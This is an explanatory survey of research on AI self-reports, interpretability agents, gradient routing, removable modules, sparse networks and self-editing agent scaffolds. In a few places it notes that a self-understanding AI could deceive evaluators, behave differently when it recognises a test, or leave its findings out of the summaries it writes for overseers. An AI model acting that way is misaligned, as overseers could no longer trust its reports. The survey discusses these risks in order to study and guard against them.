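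The explanations could be accurate even for behaviour that the explanation training had not covered. Guo and colleagues trained a model to give particular answers to nonsense questions, but not to explain those answers. The model correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answer for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers predicted this behaviour only at chance.

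An AI system that kept changing would need explanations of this kind. However, each of these models learned to explain the effect of one type of cue, an effect anyone could check by deleting the cue and rerunning the model. No experiment here required a model to report the relative strength of two motives or the rule that combined them.

### Reporting states that keep moving

Old explanations are riskier when they describe a state inside the network. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) is named after the sense by which people know where their limbs are without looking. Its main examples come from mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each word.

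A typical question is which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat". Someone with access to the network can check the answer, but it can't be inferred from the text. With 256 experts, a random guess is right 0.4% of the time. Other questions are about the model's second or third choice of next word, or the layer at which its prediction settled.

Geiping argues that a model can't learn to read a state from an outdated label, because the state is no longer there, so it can reduce its errors only by guessing the label from the surrounding text. The training therefore took each correct answer from the same pass through the network that it used to correct the model's report. It also gave less weight to questions that a lookup table could answer, for example by listing the expert that usually handles "cat". This addresses another problem Li raises, that a model can often guess a good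 explanation. For example, in "Paris is the capital of", anyone can tell that "Paris" matters more than "the".

The main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, learned to answer most kinds of question about its routing, including which expert ranked highest. It did not learn to report the leading expert's share of the routing weight. When the correct answer changed during training, the model mostly gave the current one. Models from other families also learned to report their routing, with varying success.

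Two further tests examined how fine-grained the reports are. Processing several texts together instead of one at a time introduces tiny rounding differences that can flip the router's choice between two nearly tied experts. In these cases, the model named one of the two experts but could only guess which had been chosen. In the second test, Geiping overrode the router's choices. Reports after the second stage of training stayed above chance in most versions, but not when a completely random expert replaced the leading one. A random replacement can't be inferred from the activations that normally determine the choice, so the model may have learned to predict its router's choice rather than detect which expert was actually used.

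Geiping's results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues. Answers to multiple-choice questions changed only moderately in Guo and colleagues' regularised training, whereas Geiping found that most internal states changed considerably. A developer might therefore reuse old explanations of behaviour but need new measurements to explain mechanisms.

Learning to report these states didn't make the network easier to study from outside, since simple classifiers could read its activations about as accurately before the training as afterwards. The skill may also be narrow. Tang and colleagues found that training on altered values made reports depend more on the states they described. This carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training. A system trained to report on some of its parts might therefore be unable to report on a part that nobody has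 found yet.

A model's ability to report its preferences need not grow at the same rate as its ability to act on them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), faithful self-reports lagged far behind a model's performance on the decisions, then appeared abruptly. A model could therefore act consistently on a preference for much of its training before it could report it, and a failed test midway would not show that it could never learn to.

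### Experimenting on a copy

A system with access to its own weights could also investigate a copy of itself the way human researchers would. The copy stays frozen during the investigation, so the correct answers don't change.

The best-developed form of automated research produces descriptions of directions in a network. Li and colleagues used such descriptions as training answers. The procedure has four steps:

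1. Run the network on a large amount of text and record how active the direction is at each word.
2. Collect possible descriptions of the text that activates it most.
3. Give each description to a second language model, called a simulator, which predicts from the description how active the direction will be at each word.
4. Keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the recorded activity.

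Suppose the activity at the four words of "From Tokyo to Paris" is 0, 8, 0 and 6. Given "city names", the simulator might predict 0, 10, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of .98 with the recorded activity. Given "places in Japan", it might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of .73, so the procedure would keep "city names".

An automated interpretability agent extends this by letting a language model choose the experiments. A scaffold (ordinary code that connects the model to its tools) runs each experiment and returns the result. For example, the agent might find that a direction in a copy of a shopping assistant is active on the words "discount" and "bargain", and hypothesize that it represents low prices. It could then write cheap offers that don't contain those words and check whether the direction is still active. If so, it could remove the direction and see whether the assistant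 stops favouring cheap offers. It would revise its description of the direction after each result, and stop when new tests no longer changed the description.

Such an agent would still have found only a subsystem. To find out whether that part pursues low prices, the agent would need a test like the one with the mouse and the cheese. For example, it could tell the assistant that the shop adds a large fee to any offer marked as a bargain, then check whether the part begins to favour unmarked offers. An agent can describe when a direction is active without running this test, so one that scores well on descriptions may never run it.

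### Scoring the researcher

An agent's conclusions need a check that doesn't depend on the agent. One method is to compare the agent's description with a reference. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge this comparison. In 100 comparisons between pairs of descriptions, the model and a person agreed exactly 64 times and preferred opposite descriptions three times.

When a person examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest score, the explainer was clearly at fault in only about 27% of them. In about 44%, the reference description was wrong or too vague, and in 11% the judge had made a mistake. The remaining 18% concerned directions that were active on fewer than one word in 100,000, which left too few examples to describe. In one case where the reference was wrong, the direction responded to phrases such as "rather than". The reference described technical terms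 about computing, while the explainer correctly mentioned comparisons and contrasts.

These figures show that the scores can be too low, but not how often they are too high, because the person examined only descriptions that had failed. The explainer and the judge might agree on a description that is plausible but wrong, particularly if both are language models with similar tendencies.

Simulator scores need no reference, but they test only whether an explanation predicts when a direction is active. Predicting the result of an intervention is a stricter test, since a direction that is active on cheap offers may have no effect on the recommendation. Even the best score can't show that the agent has divided the network correctly, since retraining a sparse autoencoder can change the pieces it supplies.

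Scale is another obstacle. Li says that interpretability agents are still limited by the efficiency of the tools they automate, and often just transfer the search from a person to a machine. The autoencoders that Li and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B have about 131,000 directions for each of the model's 32 layers, or about 4.2 million in total. An agent that spent one minute on each direction would need eight years, although 1,000 copies could finish in three days. But a decision may depend on how several directions interact, and there are nearly nine trillion pairs alone. The agent would have to start from a particular decision and trace the parts that influenced it, and it could miss a motive that was inactive in that case.

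### Reading relatives and successors

An agent that is a copy of the target has no obvious advantage when it reads experimental results as text. Li and colleagues measured such an advantage when the explainer received activations directly or had to predict the target's answers.

The findings are encouraging for a system examining a successor that is only a retrained version of itself. Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version have activations similar enough for one to describe the other well. This somewhat supports Clymer's suggestion that similar systems could interpret each other more easily. A successor with a different architecture would be harder to read, as the scores for Qwen show, although the designer could train a conversion between the two systems' activations.

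In the Llama comparison, a larger model explained a smaller one. An AI designing a more capable successor would have to explain a model more capable than itself, and the comparison doesn't show whether it could. Researchers could test this by training Llama-3.1-8B to describe Llama-3.1-70B, then checking whether the smaller model misses directions that Llama-3.1-70B can describe.

Li and colleagues recommend checking self-descriptions by direct experiment whenever the stakes are high. They warn that accurate explanations could lead people to trust a system too much, and that a system that understands itself better might also be better at deceiving people. For example, it might recognise when it is being evaluated and behave differently. An agent that investigates a copy of itself and also writes the summary for its overseers could leave out what it found, so the overseers would need the experimental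 records and enough independent access to the copy to repeat some of the experiments.

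## Networks trained to have separate, adjustable parts

An agent that experiments on a copy of itself has to search for parts that nobody deliberately designed. The designer of a successor could avoid much of that search by deciding before training where in the network a function will go, or how many connections the network may use.

### A test for separate tuning

To find out whether a part is separately tunable, an experimenter can change that part alone, then measure the effect on its own job and on everything else. If she does this for every part, the results form a table in which Dᵢⱼ is the change in job j after she adjusts part i. In a perfectly separable system, Dᵢⱼ is zero unless i and j are the same. A rough score for one part is

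Sᵢ = |Dᵢᵢ| / (largest |Dᵢⱼ| for any other job j).

A score of 10 means the intended effect is ten times as large as the worst side effect. A part that scores below 1 disturbs some other job more than its own.

Suppose a researcher strengthens the part of a shopping assistant that looks for low prices. The assistant will choose fast delivery less often even if its delivery part is unchanged, because a low price now outweighs a bigger difference in speed. If she only counted fast deliveries, she would wrongly conclude that the change had a side effect. She should instead look at choices between offers with the same price, where an unchanged delivery part would behave as before. She should also try several strengths, since a part that can be turned on and off may not be adjustable by degrees.

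### Deciding which data may change which weights

For each weight w, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which measures how fast the error would grow if w increased. It then moves w in the opposite direction. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask m, which is usually 0 or 1:

w → w − η × m × gradient.

Here η sets the size of the step, and m depends on both the weight and the training example. For a text about viruses, m might be 1 in one small region of the network and 0 everywhere else. The whole network still helps predict the text, but training on it changes only that region. If the knowledge is stored there, developers can later remove it by deleting the region.

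*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique, in a version that masks the error signals as they travel back through the activations. The formula above describes a simpler version from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). This version interferes less with what the other weights learn.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model so that, in most of its layers, only one coordinate of the activations could learn from the word "California". Other words, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that coordinate, although the researchers had not applied this restriction to them. Adding a single number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

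Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". Once a region helps to predict the labelled texts about a subject, it also helps with unlabelled texts about the same subject. This shrinks the errors on those texts, so training does less to teach the subject to the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to confine Spanish to a small part of a bilingual model. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

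Absorption is the main advantage over leaving unwanted text out of the training data, because filters miss some of it. The advantage may be smaller than these experiments suggest, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering can also work despite labelling errors, given enough computing power in training.

### Removing a part without damaging the rest

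The first version of gradient routing did badly on the tuning test. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small set of neurons in a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on virology texts but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, giving a score of about 0.9.

The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text, and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two documents on the subject. Afterward, its error was 0.18 higher than originally on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text, a ratio of nearly 6. The virology knowledge was mostly in the part where they wanted it. But the repair changed weights throughout the network, so the better ratio doesn't come from adjusting one part alone.

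Later versions train the network to work without its dedicated region. Shilov and colleagues did this by switching the region off during training on text they had labelled as safe. They used the method to confine biology knowledge to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. With the region deleted, the model did as well on general topics as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing power.

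Removing biology also made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Its error on these subjects was higher than that of a model trained without biology articles, but lower than that of a model trained without articles on any of the four subjects. Some of this damage is unavoidable, because knowing biology makes medical articles easier to predict. If two tasks use the same knowledge, a designer can't fully separate them without storing that knowledge twice.

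The removal was hard to undo. The model needed 350 steps of further training on a mixture that included biology to match an ordinary model in biology. A model whose biology knowledge the researchers had suppressed after normal training needed only 50 steps.

### Modules that developers can switch on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable parts at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules E₂, E₃ and so on beside the main block of neurons E₁ in each layer. The layer's output is

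E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …,

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 or 0. General text trains the main block, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the block learns to tolerate it. Text on a special subject always trains that subject's module, and trains the rest of the network only some of the time. Raising that share makes the model better at the subject but harder to separate from it.

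The researchers tested this on children's stories, giving each of four topics its own module and leaving 44 other topics to the main block. They scored performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match it. With only the module for stories about aliens switched on, the model scored 0.99 on those stories. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without any stories on that topic. The remaining ability presumably comes from what all children's stories have in common. On the 44 general topics, the model scored about 0.94.

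The researchers switched on each module in turn and measured performance on all the topics, which is close to a full tuning test, and the modules did well. In an 800-million-parameter model, the modules also did well on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The gap between retained and removed abilities grew with model size, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. One training run replaced five separate ones.

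The experiments only turned modules fully on or off, though the formula would also allow m to be ½ or 2. Further experiments would be needed to show whether a virology module at half strength gives a model half the knowledge or only garbled answers. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes the results as preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

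An existing network might gain separate parts without complete retraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into a few designated experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The method freezes the parts that all words share and trains only the experts and the routers that choose between them. Hazardous text updates the designated experts. General text is routed only to the other experts and updates those, so any hazardous knowledge they already hold gradually decays. An AI system that could reorganise itself this way would not have to build a successor from scratch.

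### A network with two goals in two places

Virology and Lisp are subjects rather than goals, so these modules are subsystems, not sub-agents. Cloud and colleagues came closer to separating goals in a simulated world, a grid of 25 squares with a diamond and a ghost. They wanted a program that went to the diamond, but only some episodes had a reward that could depend on which of the two it reached.

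The researchers gave the program two modules and a gate that mixed them. When they knew the program had reached a diamond, only the diamond module learned from that episode, and when they knew it had reached a ghost, only the ghost module did. In the remaining episodes the whole program learned as usual. After training, they set the gate to use only the diamond module. With 5% of the target squares observed, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as much observation. A program trained in the ordinary way learned to avoid ghosts when someone could check, but otherwise to go to nearby ones.

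This program has most of an explicit agent structure, including the rule that combines its parts. The gate takes a weighted average of the modules' outputs, and a linear layer turns that average into scores for the possible moves. The result is logarithmic pooling:

P(move) = P_diamond(move)^g × P_ghost(move)^(1−g) / Z,

where g is the gate's setting and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If the diamond module alone would go north with probability 0.8 and south with 0.2, and the ghost module would do the reverse, then g = ½ gives even odds and g = ¾ makes north twice as likely as south. An experimenter can therefore predict the effect of each setting from the behaviour of the separate modules. Unlike the pairs of agents that gave identical pools, these two members have known locations, and she can run either one alone.

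Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an agent must be able to adapt if its actions have different effects. The experiment did not show that each module would do this. It also used a very simple world, where a diamond-seeking module can behave coherently without its partner. Cloud and colleagues warn that removing a module from a more complex system may leave it unable to behave coherently.

### Networks with few connections

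Gradient routing assigns a function to a region of the network but leaves the workings inside that region as tangled as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to simplify the workings of the whole network. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

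The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activity. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the place where the text should end.

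A similar explanation predicted a mistake. When a list contains another list, the model has to close it with two brackets. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should dilute the average and make the model use one bracket where it needs two. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

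On the tuning test, there is better evidence for the intended effect than about side effects. Deleting a circuit badly damages the network's performance on that circuit's task. But the four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 might contribute to other tasks, so weakening the quotation-mark neuron could also change something unrelated. The bracket circuit's six components have 283 connections. Some neurons that had a clear meaning within a task also responded to other things in the wider training data.

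Individual connections may be easier to interpret in weight-sparse networks than in ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the sparse models' nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

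Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model beside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one. Translating that change into the ordinary model made it much more likely to write a single mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. An AI system might build a sparse model of a narrow part of its own behaviour, such as refusing requests, and use it to interpret and adjust that behaviour.

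### Units with a logical meaning

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, keeps the connections dense and changes what the units calculate. Each unit first computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, which measure how strongly two features are present. It then outputs either

A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A but not B").

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the first output is 0.72 and the second is 0.18. The attention heads use similar units.

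The units are readable only if A and B usually stay near 0 or 1. Oskin first encouraged this with a penalty of v(1 − v) on each value v, which disappears at both ends. But the average penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the average value. A unit that is always 1 has no variance and pays no penalty, although it carries no information. Many units went dead in this way. Only 2% of the values in the feed-forward layers (the blocks of neurons) still responded decisively to the input, and the model predicted text much worse. Adding a second penalty for units that varied too little repaired most of the damage. In the best version, which also let each unit blend its logical operation with an ordinary one, 78% of those values were decisive and responsive, and the model's overall quality matched that of an ordinary model.

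Oskin tested tuning directly by editing individual units. He changed a unit's output weights to promote a chosen word, adjusted the strength until every edit had the same intended effect, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at positions where the unit was inactive. The table compares this side effect for ordinary and legible units.

| Layers | Side effect in ordinary units, relative to legible units |
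|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1.4 times as large |
| 4–6 | 2.9 times as large |
| 7–9 | 184 times as large |
| 10–12 | 52 times as large |

The large figures depend on counting only the positions where the unit is inactive. The ordinary edits changed the predictions only about 1.4 times as much as edits to legible units when all positions are counted. Legible units therefore concentrate an edit's effect at positions where the unit is active but hardly reduce its total effect. The results also come from a single training run of each model, at 125 million parameters.

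The best edits were to units that were rarely active and always close to 0 or 1. Units whose output corresponded to a recognisable word were, if anything, slightly worse to edit. A successor could therefore have parts that its designer can adjust cleanly but can't name.

A single unit could detect a new line or a digit about as well as the whole layer, but the later layers still spread more abstract concepts over many units. Deleting any one of the "A and B" units changed almost nothing, although deleting all of them did real damage. A motive such as caution is probably abstract too, so it may also be spread over many units.

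Oskin reduced this sharing by penalising units that were active together. In the original model, changing a concept typically meant editing a group of 562 units. With the strongest penalty, editing one unit was enough, and the side effects were about 100 times smaller. Performance on the standard tests did not fall. But sharing is also how a network reuses what it has learned, and Oskin did not test whether the separated model performs worse on unfamiliar combinations of ideas.

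### Designs that separate functions in advance

Training still determines which functions all these networks have, except for the functions that a developer chooses to route. Two well-known proposals instead start from a plan of the whole system.

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* divides an agent into modules much like those of the warehouse system, with a world model, a cost module in place of the goal component, and an actor that searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. The cost has a fixed part, which contains built-in drives, and a trainable critic, which forecasts future costs. A further module, the configurator, prepares the others for the current task and can change how much each drive counts:

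fixed cost = u₁ × drive 1 + u₂ × drive 2 + ….

Suppose a cleaning robot has one drive against dirt and another against noise. A quick clean leaves 1 unit of dirt and makes 4 of noise, while a slow one leaves 2 of dirt and makes 2 of noise. With a weight of u₁ = 1 on dirt and u₂ on noise, the total penalties are 1 + 4u₂ for the quick clean and 2 + 2u₂ for the slow one, so the robot should switch to the slow clean when u₂ passes ½. The designer can calculate this threshold in advance, and changing u₂ doesn't change the predicted dirt or noise.

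The separation may not last. The critic learned to forecast costs under the old weights, so its forecasts would be wrong until it relearned them. The robot would also spend more time on slow cleaning, so if the world model keeps learning, it would get better at predicting slow cleans and perhaps worse at predicting quick ones. A tuning test should therefore measure side effects immediately after the change and again after further learning.

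Researchers have built some of these parts. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned a world model from video. After further training on robot data, it could plan for robot arms by choosing the actions whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. It has a world model, a planner and a very simple cost function, but it lacks the configurator and the adjustable set of drives, which make the proposal interesting as an explicit agent structure.

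Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) by proposing a system that doesn't act at all. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. It averages over the theories instead of choosing one:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory).

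One proposed use is as a guardrail for another AI system. Suppose a planned action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm under a theory with probability 0.9, and a 30% chance under a theory with probability 0.1. The overall risk is about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, even though the risk under the likelier theory is below that limit. In principle, the limit can be adjusted without changing any prediction, and raising it to 5% would allow the action.

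The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero that year to pursue it. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the sum over theories, and nobody would have specified that network's internal parts. The plan puts knowledge and action in separate modules, but training could still leave unplanned tendencies inside the knowledge module. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by adding code that queries it for the best action to achieve a goal and then carries out that action.

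### Whether built-in structure can keep up

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that methods based on general learning and search eventually outperform those based on human knowledge, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped at first but later held back progress. On this view, a network that has to use parts chosen by its designer will perform worse than one that can learn better parts.

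The costs measured so far vary enormously:

| Method | Largest size tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Routing one subject (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million parameters | About 5% of computing power, on general topics |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion parameters | About 6% of training on general topics, in the story test |
| Few connections (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
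| Logical units (Oskin) | 125 million parameters | No clear loss of quality |

Sutton's argument applies more strongly to a fixed list of drives or a fixed division into modules than to the other methods, since the best division might be one that no person would think of. Gradient routing determines where a network stores what it learns about viruses, without supplying any knowledge about them. Limiting the number of connections doesn't build in knowledge either, and it requires more computation largely because it uses hardware inefficiently. The methods that require less computation separate a few subjects and leave the rest of the network as it was, whereas limiting connections simplifies the whole network.

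An AI designer might reduce the computation and labor required. Gao and colleagues say that their training leaves many neurons unused and that better software for sparse calculations would help. AI systems increasingly work on engineering problems of this kind. Each circuit that Gao and colleagues explained in detail also took about a day of a researcher's time, and many copies of an AI system could do that work at once. Letting an AI system search through possible designs would also fit Sutton's lesson, because the structure would come from search rather than human intuition.

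However, only improvements specific to structured networks would close the gap. If an AI designer cut the computing power needed for sparse models by a factor of 20 and for ordinary ones by a factor of 10, a 1,000-fold difference would shrink only to 500-fold. Researchers could measure progress by giving an AI system a fixed amount of computing power and asking it for the most capable network that scores at least 10, for example, on the tuning test for every listed part. Repeating this with each new generation of AI systems would show whether the computing power needed for networks with separate parts was falling relative to ordinary networks.

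The designer would also have to decide what the parts should be. Gradient routing needs labeled training data, which is easy to supply for topics like virology or Lisp. To give caution or curiosity its own region, someone would have to identify which training examples teach it, and most examples probably teach several motives at once. An AI system could label far more data than people could, but any mistake about its own motives would carry over into the labels and its successor.

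## AI systems that design systems of explicit agents

An AI designer can leave a network's insides as they are and write explicit structure in the scaffold, the code around the network (also called a harness). The scaffold determines what text each model call receives, which tools the model may use and what happens to its answer. Language models can read and write this code like any other program.

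### Programs that a model writes

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had one language model design systems for another to run. The designer, or meta agent, was GPT-4, and its designs called the cheaper GPT-3.5. A framework of under 100 lines handled routine work such as sending prompts, so each design was a single Python function that took in a task and returned an answer. The search had four steps:

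1. Put some known designs in an archive, such as having several copies of a model debate.
2. Show the archive to the meta agent, which describes a new design, writes the code and checks twice that the idea is new.
3. Test the design on practice problems, letting the meta agent repair errors up to five times.
4. Add the design and its score to the archive, then return to step 2.

After 30 rounds, the best design for mathematics scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best human design. In reading comprehension the scores were 79.4 and 65.8. In science they were 34.6% and 31.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked knowledge that the science questions required and that no arrangement of calls could supply.

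In a separate run on visual puzzles, the best design generated several solutions, asked simulated experts to criticise them for traits such as efficiency and simplicity, and combined the best revisions. Its feedback step combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12.

Such a program comes close to an explicit agent structure, because the code contains each critic's instructions and the rule for combining the results. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes designs easier to debug and audit, but they didn't measure how well people understood them. The meta agent's names for its designs were not always helpful. The researchers renamed one design because its original name was confusing, and another was called "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop" although image support was only planned.

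### Agents that edit their own code

The meta agent in that search never changed. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, instead had a coding agent improve itself. In each round, the best version so far reads an archive of earlier versions and their results, chooses an improvement and makes it in a copy of its own code. The new version then takes the same tests. The best version is the one with the highest value of

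U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds),

where cost and time are per problem and capped at those limits. Running out of time halves the result.

Because people wrote this objective down, anyone can calculate how it ranks agents. An agent that scores 50%, costs $2 and takes 120 seconds per problem gets 0.60, the same as one that scores 35%, costs $1 and takes 60 seconds.

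Over 15 rounds, the agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. At the start, it could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. It wrote tools for changing selected lines and for finding where a program defines a name. Some of the early gain came from editing faster, which helped the agent finish within the five-minute limit. With 50 tasks, luck alone can easily move a score by 7 percentage points, and one late version fell to 27%.

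The agent hardly improved on difficult mathematics and science questions. It could consult o3-mini, a reasoning model that by itself scored 87% on the mathematics test and 79% on the science test, but the whole system averaged 76% across the two. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's extra reasoning steps interrupted the reasoning the model had learned in training.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The new system uses tests instead of proofs. It picks a parent at random from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring, so it doesn't always build on the best agent. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and adds it to its code. The archive keeps any offspring that can still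 edit code, because a version with a low score may lead to a better one later.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified tasks had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most changes were again to editing tools and workflow, such as making several attempts and using another model call to choose between them. Both projects relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the scores are now dated.

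People can trace every change because the archive records each version and its parent. But Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated editing could make an agent's logic too complex to understand. The agents read their own scaffold code and logs, but they did not examine the model's weights, which stayed frozen.

### Later self-editing systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine still used a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn test logs into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the score on new papers rose from 0 to 0.71, although the initial agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. Early versions used prompts with a "rigorous" persona. Later ones used checklists and decision rules, so the scaffold became more explicit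 even though selection rewarded scores, not readability. The paper says that its results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other researchers have changed the evidence that an agent uses to edit itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares results across several tasks and lines of descent, whereas earlier systems based each edit on one attempt at one task. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent inspects the code, scores and execution records of earlier scaffolds before writing a new one.

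Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to agents that run machine-learning experiments. In eight days, their system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, including a new search policy and better ways to manage memory. The agent's score on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people at the company Weco had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

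Weco was testing its own product, however, and its staff had built the agent that proposed the rewrites. When one of the discovered agents took over that job, it kept finding improvements, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was any better at this than the staff-built agent. Gains may also fail to carry over to other tasks. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites work by Wang and others in which automatic changes to scaffolds brought limited gains on tasks outside the search.

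### Sub-agents in coding tools

Everyday coding tools also use explicit agents. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the main agent can start another agent by giving it a written task. A developer can define the new agent in a short text file that contains its instructions, the tools it may use and the model it should run on. The new agent works in its own context (the text that the model can see) and reports back when it finishes.

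The self-improving agent from Robeyns and colleagues began with a similar design. Its main agent has no tools for doing substantive work and has to pass jobs to a coding agent, a problem solver or a reasoning agent. When a helper finishes, only a summary of its working text remains in the main agent's context. Every 30 seconds, an overseer (another model call) reads a record of all the agents' actions, and it can warn or cancel an agent that is stuck or has strayed from its task.

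Tools like these use "sub-agent" for any agent that another agent starts. A sub-agent would pass the test from Kenton and colleagues only if it also adapted when its actions had different effects. For example, a sub-agent that checks code would have to stop using its usual test command if it learned that the command now deletes the results.

A developer can adjust several settings of one helper without touching the code of the others:

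| Setting | What the code guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The agent receives different instructions | Whether it follows them |
| Tools | The agent can't call a tool it doesn't have | Whether it asks another agent to do the job |
| Memory | The agent receives only the chosen notes and files | What the model learned in training |
| Budget | The agent stops at the limit | How good its work is by then |

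These guarantees are stronger than any researchers have achieved for parts inside a neural network. But the agents read one another's output, so changing one can still affect what the others do.

### The same model behind every part

Suppose a shopping system has one agent that scores offers for price and another that scores them for delivery, both from 0 to 10. The scaffold then calculates

total = w × price score + (1 − w) × delivery score.

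If one offer scores 9 for price and 3 for delivery, and another scores 5 and 8, the cheaper offer wins when w is above 5/9. The designer can work this out in advance. Now suppose that both agents run on the same model, which has picked up a liking for a famous brand and gives that brand 2 extra points on every score. The brand's total rises by

2w + 2(1 − w) = 2,

whatever the value of w. The designer can adjust the balance between price and delivery perfectly and still have no control over the preference for the brand.

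Agents that share a model may also share its weaknesses. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) tested 30 agents from one model family. All 30 failed at least one task in common, and a majority failed 23 of the 55 tasks. Unrelated models would also fail the same very hard tasks, so the shared model may explain only some of this overlap. A designer could give each agent a different model, but would then have several opaque parts instead of one.

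The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model inside it. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent still solved about 20% of the tasks, while the evolved agent rose from 50% to 59.5%.

Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger dependence in *Singularity-Bench*. They gave coding agents six jobs in AI development and scored them on a scale where 1 equals the performance of software built by people. Four models did the jobs in two scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

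| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 0.656 | 0.373 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.607 | 0.223 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.599 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.487 | 0.697 |

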